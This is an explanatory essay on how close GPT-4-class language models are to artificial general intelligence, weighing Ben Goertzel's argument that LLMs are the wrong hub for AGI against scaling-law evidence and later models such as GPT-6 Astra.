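# How close GPT-4-class language models are to artificial general intelligence, and Ben Goertzel's alternative

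## What AGI means, what GPT-4 is, and who Ben Goertzel is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including tasks unlike those it was built or trained for. Researchers have no agreed test for it. How close AGI might be became a pressing question in March 2023, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. It could write working code, pass professional examinations and hold a conversation on almost any subject.

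Researchers at Microsoft, who had early access to GPT-4 because the company had invested heavily in OpenAI, published a paper with the phrase "sparks" of AGI in its title. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed: "On the road to AGI, Large Language Models are an off-ramp." Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to popularise the term AGI, held a view between these two. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) argued that an LLM could be a significant part of a system with all the intellectual abilities of a person, but was the wrong choice for its central part. He wrote that improving LLMs step by step would not produce such a system with any amount of computing power that people could realistically assemble.

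These positions are partly about different questions. The Microsoft group made a claim about how much GPT-4 could do, while LeCun and Goertzel made claims about whether this line of work leads to AGI. A model can be far more able than its predecessors and still belong to a line of work that stops short of AGI, so evidence of rising ability counts against Goertzel only if he said those abilities would not come.

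### How a GPT-4-class model works

Before the model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000. The network then replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called its representation, and everything after that is arithmetic on those lists.

The arithmetic follows a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, calculates how relevant the earlier tokens are to each token and mixes information from the relevant ones into that token's representation. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the representation of "it" can include information from "trophy". The second part, a smaller network, processes each token's representation separately. After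 the last layer, the model turns the final token's representation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again to get the next. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, and much of the mathematical work on transformers relies on this.

Training sets the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. At the start they are random. The model reads a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program scores it with a loss:

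$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ in the text. The loss is large when the model assigned the true next token a low probability. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the loss, and the program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This process repeats over an enormous amount of text. Nobody labels the text or programs in facts about grammar, chemistry or law.

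Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that a system that masters predicting the next word acquires the means to do many other tasks, because predicting text well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Musser reports this argument in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026).

After this stage, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so OpenAI tuned GPT-4 with human feedback. In the standard recipe, people first write examples of good answers, and the model trains on them. People then compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's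 size or the details of its design, so outsiders know only this general recipe and how the model behaves.

After training, the model's weights are fixed. GPT-4 can use whatever is in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can attend to at once, so it can pick up a new rule during a conversation and apply it. But the conversation doesn't change the weights, so the model itself learns nothing lasting unless its developer trains it again. A GPT-4-class model, meaning one of about GPT-4's ability, therefore doesn't learn from a year of use the way a person learns from a year in a job. Developers can give it notes to consult, but people still disagree about whether notes are an adequate substitute in the stronger models that followed.

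### Where the term came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper prepared for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that automated arms production would push rival powers towards striking first. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. They need not resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they can do the work.

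The paper had no following among AI researchers, and the people who spread the term arrived at it separately. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and the software developer Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed bound to annoy people, so he asked friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur, remembered it slightly differently in an interview published by Intel, saying that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use some years later.

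The editors passed over the existing term "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed dismissive of programs such as the chess machine Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General intelligence" also recalled the *g* factor in psychology, the common ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel was never very fond of the phrase, since no real system is fully general and intelligence has no settled definition.

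Voss and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who had also taken part in the discussions about the title, contributed to *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Pennachin. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but its publisher, Springer, lists the hardcover as appearing on 30 November 2006. Wang later did much of the work of establishing AGI as a field. His online introduction, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), which he still updates, describes a workshop of about 40 people in 2006, annual conferences from 2008 and a journal from 2009. He writes that many of those involved saw AGI as the original aim of AI, with a "G" added because "AI" had come to mean work on single problems.

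They did not agree on what the "G" required. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Such a system may know nothing about plumbing today, as long as it could learn it. Under another reading, which Wang calls intuitive and widely accepted, an AGI is a system that can solve the problems people can solve. An LLM that already answers most questions looks close to that goal, but under the 2007 statement, what it already answers matters less than how well it copes with something new. Wang traces many of the current quarrels about LLMs to the reading based on human problem-solving.

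### Narrow, closed-scope and general

Goertzel's working definition of AGI is deliberately loose. In his 2023 paper, a generally intelligent system has abilities that are not limited to a specific set of tasks. It generalises what it has learned, even to contexts very different from those it has met, and interprets tasks flexibly in the context of the wider world. He does not think the looseness matters much, and compares it to biology, where researchers study viruses without a precise definition of life.

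AGI is traditionally contrasted with narrow AI, which somebody usually has to reprogram when its task or setting changes a little. GPT-4 plainly does not behave like that, but Goertzel still classes it as narrow. He explains its apparent generality with a new term, closed-scope AI, meaning a system whose abilities stay within a fixed set of tasks, however large. For an LLM, the set is some portion of the tasks that people have exemplified on the internet. The model seems general to its user because this set is far wider than any one person's repertoire. On his account, though, the set ends where human knowledge stood when the developer collected the training text. People keep going past that point, and much of what the internet now shows how to do was beyond everyone a hundred years ago.

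The last comparison is less fair than it looks, because it compares one model with all of humanity over a century. Most individuals never add to the stock of human skills either. The idea is also hard to test, since outsiders rarely know exactly what a model was trained on, and a task that looks new may recombine familiar ones. Agüera y Arcas draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. Musser reports that he treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were already general though barely articulate. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig based the claim on the models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Goertzel would reply that those things were still in the training text. Only performance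 on problems demonstrably absent from that text can distinguish between the two views.

The core AGI hypothesis, which Goertzel named in 2014, underlies this. It holds that building broad, strongly generalising intelligence is a different kind of undertaking from building narrower systems. Most researchers around the AGI conferences have worked from some version of it. Anyone who accepts it will see little reason to expect narrower systems to develop gradually into general intelligence, but researchers can readily speak of "sparks" of AGI if they reject it. Goertzel acknowledges that AI researchers at large have no consensus on the hypothesis.

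He also sets a stricter standard, "human-capable AGI," which is a general intelligence at least as able as people in every major aspect of human intelligence. He prefers this term to the usual "human-level AGI" because computers already far exceed people at some mental tasks, so a machine that matches people everywhere will be vastly superhuman in places. A system with one serious deficit fails the standard, however strong it is elsewhere, so calling a model not human-capable doesn't indicate how far it falls short.

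### Goertzel's stake, and the laboratories'

Goertzel, born in Rio de Janeiro in 1966, took a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University and taught at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia before starting his own companies. He has spent most of his career building rivals to mainstream AI. When the AGI book came out, he was chief executive of Novamente, a firm trying to commercialise his and Pennachin's AGI design, and the book has a chapter on it. He later led the development of OpenCog, an open-source framework in which several methods of reasoning and learning share one store of knowledge; its current version is OpenCog Hyperon. He founded and runs SingularityNET, a project to distribute AI over blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls), and he chairs the society behind the AGI conferences. In his 2023 paper, he lists SingularityNET, OpenCog and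 a third venture, TrueAGI, as his affiliations, and names Hyperon as one system that might combine the parts that LLMs lack. The case for funding his alternative largely disappears if scaling, the improvement of models mainly by adding data, parameters and computation, is enough to reach AGI.

The other side has more money at stake. The "sparks" paper came from a company with a large investment in the maker of the model the paper praised. Agüera y Arcas works for Google, which sells LLMs. Musser writes that the term AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment, and the laboratories that receive this money have told investors, in effect, that the current approach can still produce much more progress. Financial interests like these are a reason to give more weight to measurements that outsiders can repeat than to either side's description of its own systems, though they don't show that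 anyone is wrong.

### Why the question has moved since 2023

GPT-4 is no longer close to the strongest model. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. In September 2026 Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167, the highest score at that point. The gain of about 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months, and the next 17 points took 13. Because the scale has no natural zero, only the differences between scores are meaningful, and Astra's score does not make it a third more intelligent than GPT-4. The index covers only abilities that somebody has turned into a test, so it does little to answer Goertzel's question about open-ended novelty.

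When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. Musser asked Goertzel, who had been using the model, for his view. Goertzel said that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, though it worked faster and let him get more done, and that it still lacked a creative spark. He has three decades of experience in the field, so comparing Astra's work to his own is a considerable concession about its ability. His remark about creativity is one user's impression.

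The 2023 dispute is now two questions, whether Goertzel described GPT-4 correctly and whether later models refute his forecast. The second depends partly on whether those models count as the incremental improvement he said would fail or the kind of design change he said was necessary. Their makers added data and computation, but they also used reinforcement learning to train the models to write out long reasoning before answering, and added software that supplies tools and memory.

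Different kinds of evidence on both questions can establish different things. Mathematical results about transformers can prove that a given kind of network cannot perform some computation, but only under stated assumptions, which may not hold for a model that writes down intermediate steps or calls a calculator. Experiments can isolate a particular failure and show its cause, but a finding about GPT-4 can't be assumed to apply to a later model until someone repeats the experiment on it. Scorecards based on a definition of AGI turn vague claims into numbers, but they have all the weaknesses of the definition. Tests on newly written problems bear most directly on the dispute over closed scope. Observing systems at work for hours or days reveals weaknesses in memory, learning and judgement that short questions don't test. The record of rival designs, including Goertzel's, shows whether anyone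 has a working alternative, though the rivals have had a tiny fraction of the money. Expert forecasts show what informed people believe, and some are now old enough to check.

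## Goertzel's argument that language models will not become AGI

Goertzel never lays his case out as a formal argument. Most of *Generative AI vs. AGI* is a survey of what GPT-4 and its contemporaries did well and badly in 2023, and he explains what he thinks connects the failures mainly in the closing pages. Put in order, his reasoning has four premises:

1. An LLM stores knowledge as a huge collection of special cases. Its weights determine which of those cases are relevant to the present situation, and it answers by recombining them.
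2. General intelligence depends on abstract representations, and on the ability to form new ones and reorganise old ones through experience.
3. Tools, memories and other programs added to an LLM don't change how the LLM itself represents knowledge. If the LLM coordinates the whole system, its limits become the system's limits.
4. Making the LLM bigger would overcome those limits only with far more computing power than anyone can realistically assemble.

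Goertzel concludes that an LLM can be a component of a human-level AGI, possibly an important one, but not the hub that coordinates the other components and lets them share knowledge.

Goertzel uses the first premise to explain two common complaints about GPT-4, that it invented facts and that it wrote in clichés. A network trained to produce likely continuations will usually state a truth that appears often in its training text. When the truth is rare in that text, the network can be just as likely to produce a falsehood that statistically resembles the text. Clichés are likely continuations almost by definition. This explanation fits the first stage of GPT-4's training better than the second, which used human feedback to reward the answers people preferred.

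He adds that one bad step in a long chain of reasoning ruins everything after it. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it completes $n$ steps correctly with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, it completes a 50-step argument correctly about 8% of the time, and at 99%, about 61% of the time. But the formula assumes that the model never notices a mistake, and Goertzel describes a method that lets it do so. When GPT-4 wrote and ran programs to check its own answers, its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 54% to 84%. He expected such methods to help in applications but not to reach the level of real work in science or philosophy.

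### Hub and component

In a November 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 211*), Goertzel distinguished between using an LLM as the hub of a system and using it as a component. He expected OpenAI to build a system with one or more LLMs at the centre, calling on other programs such as an image generator or Wolfram Alpha, which does exact mathematics. In his own design, Hyperon, the centre is a large graph of knowledge called the Atomspace, and an LLM can sit at the edge and exchange information with it. He thought such a system might reach AGI sooner than one with no LLM.

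The choice of hub matters to Goertzel because different kinds of knowledge need different representations. An LLM's representations suit language, Wolfram Alpha's suit logic and algebra, and a system that learns to use tools would need a third kind. Connecting the three systems doesn't produce a representation that combines their strengths. He draws an analogy from *The Prehistory of the Mind*, in which the archaeologist Steven Mithen proposed that modern human intelligence arose when the abilities behind language and toolmaking began to work together. Goertzel suggests that, if Mithen is right, this was possible because the evolving cortex could create representations that neither ability would have needed alone.

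A hub that can write and run programs may not need a single representation that suits every task, though. In his 2026 post *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel called for machinery that can compose basic operations into new behaviour and inspect its own intermediate steps. A reader replied that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code already works rather like this, since it writes its reasoning as a program or script, runs it, looks at the result and revises. The reader added that people have no reasoning engine in their heads either, and have to write things down and check them. Although this is only a blog comment, it addresses the weakest point in the third premise. Goertzel shows that adding a calculator doesn't alter an LLM's weights, but not that the combined system is limited to what the weights can do alone.

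### What he rules out

Goertzel's claim covers "contemporary interactive large language models". These include chatbots, versions fine-tuned for particular behaviour, and hybrids with tools from other branches of AI, provided that the LLM coordinates the tools and is the main thing the user deals with. He excludes systems in which an LLM is one part among several and contributes less than half of the intelligence. He also excludes future descendants of LLMs with "radically novel" designs or learning methods, such as replacing backpropagation with a significantly different learning algorithm, or training a transformer jointly with a large knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between things).

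Goertzel treats the second example as a radical change, but elsewhere in the paper he proposes joint training with a knowledge graph as a partial cure for invented facts, and says this would not move "too far beyond the fundamental transformer architecture". He also cites ERNIE, a 2019 system whose developers trained a transformer to draw on such a graph. He admits that borderline cases could make his category too broad to mean anything, but he saw none in 2023.

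He also lists the modest upgrades that he expected the companies to make:

- online learning, in which the network's weights change as new data comes in;
- external memory, giving the LLM a long-term store;
- the ability to decide, while running, when to read from that memory and when to write to it;
- training to make plans that combine several outside tools;
- a knowledge graph that the LLM and its tools share.

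This list makes Goertzel's claim much bolder. An LLM that learned continuously from experience, remembered its past and planned with tools would have most of what people usually say LLMs lack, yet he predicts that it would still fall short of AGI. It is also surprising that he calls online learning modest, since *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists continual learning as an open problem.

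By these definitions, the models that followed GPT-4 mostly fall inside the category. As far as outsiders know, they are still transformers trained by backpropagation, and the LLM still directs the tools. Their extra reinforcement learning does not exclude them, because Goertzel describes LLMs as already having reinforcement learning in 2023. He did say it was unclear what would happen if someone trained an LLM on several rewards over several timescales. But if such a model became as capable as a human, he could not fairly say that it was a different kind of system.

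### The comparison with the human mind

Goertzel also argues from what cognitive scientists think a mind contains, so that readers don't conclude that a few repairs would turn an LLM into an AGI. He uses the Standard Model of the Mind, which John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published in 2017. It combines assumptions common to several cognitive architectures, which are designs that specify a mind's parts and how they work together.

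The model has five main parts: perception, motor control, working memory, and two long-term memories. Declarative memory holds facts and, in some versions, past events. Procedural memory holds skills as rules that link conditions to actions. Perception places symbols in working memory. The rules in procedural memory respond to the contents of working memory, and one deliberate act is selected. The act might be retrieving a fact, taking a step of reasoning or beginning a movement. It changes the contents of working memory, so different rules respond next. In people this cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. All long-term memory changes continuously as a side effect of use.

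Goertzel calls his comparison a rough start. He grants that language is a clear strength of LLMs, and he finds gaps nearly everywhere else.

| Faculty | What he granted LLM-centred systems in 2023 | What he found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | Associative lookup somewhat like human recall | A lifelong record of the system's own experience, indexed by time, place and its relation to itself and others |
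| Working memory | A sophisticated form for language, through attention | Buffers for other kinds of information, and the repeated exchange with long-term memory that long reasoning needs |
| Procedural memory | Descriptions of procedures in words or code, and some reasoning about them | Skills grounded in a model of what actions do to the world |
| Reasoning | Many everyday and mathematical problems, some with outside tools | Reliability as the steps multiply or depart from the training data |
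| Action | Very rough plans for movement | Coordination of a complex body, such as a humanoid robot's, towards a goal |
| Goals | Reasoning about goals, and simple pursuit of a user's goal with added software | Sustained pursuit in a complex environment, and ways to refine, balance and drop goals |
| Self-monitoring | Very little, even within one conversation | The ability to treat its own history and internal states as something to think about |
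| Other minds | Success on common puzzles about false beliefs | Understanding others by analogy with its own experience |

The last three rows don't correspond to parts of the Standard Model. Laird and his colleagues hold that planning, language and understanding other people need no special modules, because they arise from long sequences of ordinary cycles. An LLM therefore departs from the model by lacking the memory and continuous learning that would produce these abilities. Lacking a module for goals is not in itself a departure. Goertzel also repeatedly cites missing episodic memory when he explains these rows.

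A harness, the software that gives an LLM tools, memory and a loop in which to act, also brings the LLM closer to the model's outline. The harness calls the LLM, adds the result to the context window and calls it again, so the context window partly serves as working memory and the LLM selects one act at a time. This setup still lacks continuous learning, so the memory rows are stronger evidence for Goertzel than the rows about goals or other minds.

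### Does breadth become generality?

If Goertzel's core AGI hypothesis is true, widening a system's closed scope will never make that scope open-ended. But he can't use the hypothesis to prove that LLMs will fall short, because anyone who expects them to become general already rejects it. The independent evidence has to come from his first premise, and some of the best counterexamples to that premise are in his own work.

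One is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that researchers trained on sequences of Othello moves, with no information about the board. They then trained a second network to recover which squares each player held from the first one's internal activity. The model had built something like a map of the board because a map helps to predict legal moves. In other experiments, researchers taught models to connect some compass directions or shades of colour with a simple world, and the models worked out others. Goertzel accepts that these models learned abstractions, but he replies that the Othello board is tiny and the games cover it thoroughly. He argues that text covers the real world unevenly, so an LLM's picture of the world is made of fragments that don't quite agree.

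Goertzel's own conversations with GPT-4 are harder to explain this way. He found that it could reason sensibly about an ethical dilemma among aliens with unfamiliar customs, which he took as a sign that it did more than match situations from its training data. He described a harder test in the Jim Rutt Show interview. He and a colleague, Greg Meredith, had invented a way to take the directional derivative of a data structure, which was new as far as they knew. Given the definition, GPT-4 worked out whether the usual rules of calculus applied and how to use the idea for optimisation. It defined the second derivative badly, then produced another version after Goertzel explained what was wrong. He compared the result to the work of a master's student who has learned the formal methods. GPT-4 had not come up with the original idea and couldn't tell when it had misunderstood it. That is a serious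 limitation, but it is different from being unable to go beyond the training text.

These cases make the first premise a claim about degree. LLMs form some abstractions, and Goertzel says they need a great deal of repetitive data to do it well. His conclusion then depends on how quickly LLMs gain useful abstractions as developers add data and computation, which he does not measure. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had shown how to achieve abstract reasoning or complex language processing with a purely "subsymbolic" approach, a category that includes neural networks. By 2023 he acknowledged that LLMs had made this untrue for language, which is a reason for caution about his conclusion.

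### Does AGI have to resemble a human mind?

The Standard Model describes people, and Goertzel doesn't think every general intelligence must be built like a person. In the interview he called Hyperon the least human-like of the main approaches he discussed. He therefore can't treat every difference between an LLM and a person as a defect. For example, he says that giving GPT-4 a calculator makes sense for a product but differs from how a student thinks. He is right about the difference, but it is a weak objection if the machine gets the right answer.

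Past work on cognitive architectures also gives little reason to treat the Standard Model as a blueprint for AGI. Goertzel concedes that researchers in that tradition focused on the whole diagram and therefore produced less dramatic results in any one part. Nobody has shown that a system with all the parts would be generally intelligent.

His answer also depends on which definition of intelligence he applies. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed judging human-level AI by whether machines could do most paid human work. Goertzel writes that, by a standard like this, an LLM with a moderately better grasp of reality and the right connections to the world could come "quite close" to human-capable AGI. This is a large concession, since the paper otherwise argues that LLMs will not become AGI. His case is much weaker against the claim that LLMs could do most existing jobs than against the claim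 that they could continue human discovery without people, which is where it is strongest.

Even if Goertzel is right that LLMs represent the world badly, their design may not be the cause. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* divides researchers who doubt scaling into those who blame LLMs' structure and those who blame how developers train them. Goertzel attributes invented facts to training, but his argument about special cases is about structure. If training is the main fault, developers could correct it and keep the LLM as the hub.

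### What would refute the claim

Goertzel limits his claim to "realizable amounts of compute resources" but gives no figure. This limit answers the objection that a big enough network could in principle learn anything. He agrees, and says that next-token prediction could lead to AGI with unlimited resources. His claim could still be proved wrong without a figure, because any amount of computing that a laboratory has actually used is realisable. If a system built around an LLM became as capable as a human tomorrow, he would be wrong.

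Short of that, very little would count against his claim, because his strict standard for human-capable AGI lets it stand as long as LLMs have one serious weakness. In a few places he also describes a deficit in a way that no behaviour could disprove. He writes that improved LLMs are unlikely to relate to their users in any genuine way, "though they may get better at faking this". He recognised the danger in the interview, where he warned against defining AGI as whatever LLMs can't yet do. His defence was that their design explains why they fail, so his argument again depends on the first premise.

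His more specific predictions are easier to check:

- He wrote that no variation on transformers would reach the level of PhD research in complex reasoning, though he presented this as an intuition. In September 2026, as Mondaq's *Special Edition* reports, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. This would settle one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The proof had not passed peer review. If it holds, and the model is a transformer, the prediction has failed in mathematics.
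- He told the podcast that the next few versions of LLMs would not make leaps like those of Albert Einstein or the jazz composer Thelonious Monk. He imagined a world populated by LLMs just good enough to graduate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or a leading music college, and expected its science and music to stagnate. Nobody can run that experiment, and people will disagree about which achievements count as leaps.
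- It would not surprise him, he said in the same interview, if GPT-6 could produce an average master's thesis in science. Examiners could test this directly by marking such theses without knowing who wrote them.
- On invented facts he changed his mind within two months. In the September 2023 paper he thought that a thorough solution at feasible cost probably needed a fundamentally different design. By November he expected developers to remove most of them without one, by reading signs of invention in the network's internal activity. He added that this would help applications without bringing AGI closer.
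- He proposed a milestone for software design. From a one-sentence request, an LLM-led system would build an app that finds background music for an advertisement, choosing and connecting the necessary tools itself. He thought that upgraded LLMs might manage this, and that it would be a step towards human-capable AGI in that field. The way the reader of his 2026 post describes Claude Code suggests that such systems now work in roughly this way.

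The PhD prediction matters most because it is the only one in which Goertzel names a level of ability and says the whole family of designs can't reach it.

### How he puts it in 2026

Goertzel has kept his central claim but softened its wording. In January 2026, he wrote in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, 2026) that continued scaling of current LLMs "likely won't deliver" human-level AGI, though he expects other approaches to reach it within a few years. He also predicted that AI would contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems during the year, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems. This prediction fits badly with his earlier remarks about transformers and PhD-level reasoning, but he didn't say which kind of AI would do it and may have had hybrid systems in mind.

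In the OpenBGI post, Goertzel restates his position on hubs and components. He also claims that progress per unit of computing has flattened over the last two generations of models, so that ten times the training computation now brings only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks. He gives no source, and it is unclear what a twofold improvement means on a test with a maximum score. Epoch's index of AI ability has risen at least as fast since GPT-5 as before it, but this doesn't directly contradict him, because the index tracks progress over time rather than per unit of computing. Goertzel also uses the post to seek recruits and investors for OpenBGI, an organisation he is founding to develop and sell his alternative.

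Goertzel's list of what LLMs lack has changed less than the models have. He still wants a system with memory that persists between sessions, reasoning it can inspect, and a model of itself. He now also wants language models trained from the start to act, rather than text predictors that developers later turn into agents. He dismisses the memory that companies have added since 2023 as a workaround in the surrounding software. This is consistent with his third premise and with his 2023 view that adding external memory would not be enough. His complaint that models answer in a single opaque pass through the network fits GPT-4 better than it fits models that write out long reasoning before answering.

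In September 2026, after OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society, which Goertzel chairs, published a comparison of the model with researchers' proposed tests. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) objects that neither man named a definition or a standard of evidence. It also reports that Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. A closed-scope system should do badly on this test unless its developers had trained it on environments much like those in the test.

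## The case for scaling, and what was added after GPT-4

Supporters of scaling reject Goertzel's claim that a bigger LLM could overcome its limits only with unrealistic amounts of computing power. They point out that an LLM's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls predictably as developers add data, parameters and computation. Models with lower loss have so far been able to do a wider range of tasks. Supporters also argue that general methods which exploit computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise, and that AI systems have repeatedly overcome the obstacles sceptics point to.

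Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, holds a strong form of this view. In 2026, he said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected it within a couple of years, according to the trade magazine R&D World. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a weaker form in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He thinks extrapolating from LLM scaling is the best way to forecast AI progress, whether or not LLMs themselves become AGI.

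### How loss falls with size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, the largest with about 16 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), on up to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

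The group then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, it gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 \approx 1.81$$

Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computation. Because the loss $L$ is a logarithm, $e^{-L}$ is the probability that the model typically gives to the true next token. That probability rises from about 14% to 16%, and under the formula, no model can exceed about 18%.

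Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that the published constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in an original graph and fitted the formula again. The original team had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which distorts the data term by about 13%. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the team's lead authors confirmed. The corrected constants are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla and to two further steps, each with ten times the parameters and tokens of the one before.

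| Parameters and tokens | Computation (operations) | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion, 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion, 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

With either set, each hundredfold increase in computation reduces loss by about half as much as the previous one, or slightly less. The scaling law therefore includes diminishing returns. Supporters of scaling have never denied this, but they claim that small reductions in loss are worth a great deal.

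The Chinchilla paper's practical advice has held up better than the constants it estimated. Earlier research at OpenAI had suggested using most of any extra computation to train a bigger network. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should instead increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text, and beat it on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reworks the derivation under various changes to its assumptions and finds that the advice still holds.

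Extrapolation is riskier, since a 700-billion-parameter model is more than 40 times as large as any that the team used in the fit. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which size and data interact instead of contributing separate terms. When the researchers fitted both formulas to a restricted set of training runs and predicted runs far outside it, Chinchilla's formula had about six times the error of the new one. On the full set, the two errors were nearly equal. A laboratory can thus predict the loss of its next model fairly well, but a forecast several models ahead depends on which formula it picks.

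### What the loss leaves out

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any ability that people care about. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and that a better model goes from guessing these tokens to calculating them, raising the probability it gives them from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by only $\ln(90)/1000$, or 0.0045, which is less than a twentieth of the drop from 1.94 to 1.81. A developer can't tell from the change in loss whether the model has learned arithmetic or become slightly better at punctuation.

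A smooth fall in loss can also produce a sudden jump in what a model can do, because the chance of completing a long chain of steps rises steeply as each step becomes more reliable. Researchers call abilities that seem to appear suddenly "emergent". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists them, along with inverse scaling and grokking, among the complications to an otherwise orderly pattern. In inverse scaling, bigger models do worse at a task. For example, a bigger model may be more likely to complete a famous saying when asked for an altered version. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise from them.

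The evidence that lower loss brings broader ability therefore has to come from experience with trained models rather than from the formula, and that evidence is good. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. But these results don't settle the dispute with Goertzel, because an LLM could lower its loss either by forming better abstractions or by storing more special cases.

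### The bitter lesson

The historical argument for scaling comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton saw a pattern across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off. Eventually a simpler method that can use far more computation overtakes their program.

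Sutton's first example is chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, except that programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that used knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

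Sutton's argument is a serious challenge to Goertzel, whose alternative begins with a theory of what a mind contains. Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to build in only the methods that can discover them. However, his examples are all single problems with a clear measure of success, so they don't establish that the same pattern holds for general intelligence. He also chose only successes, which leaves out any case where more computation didn't help.

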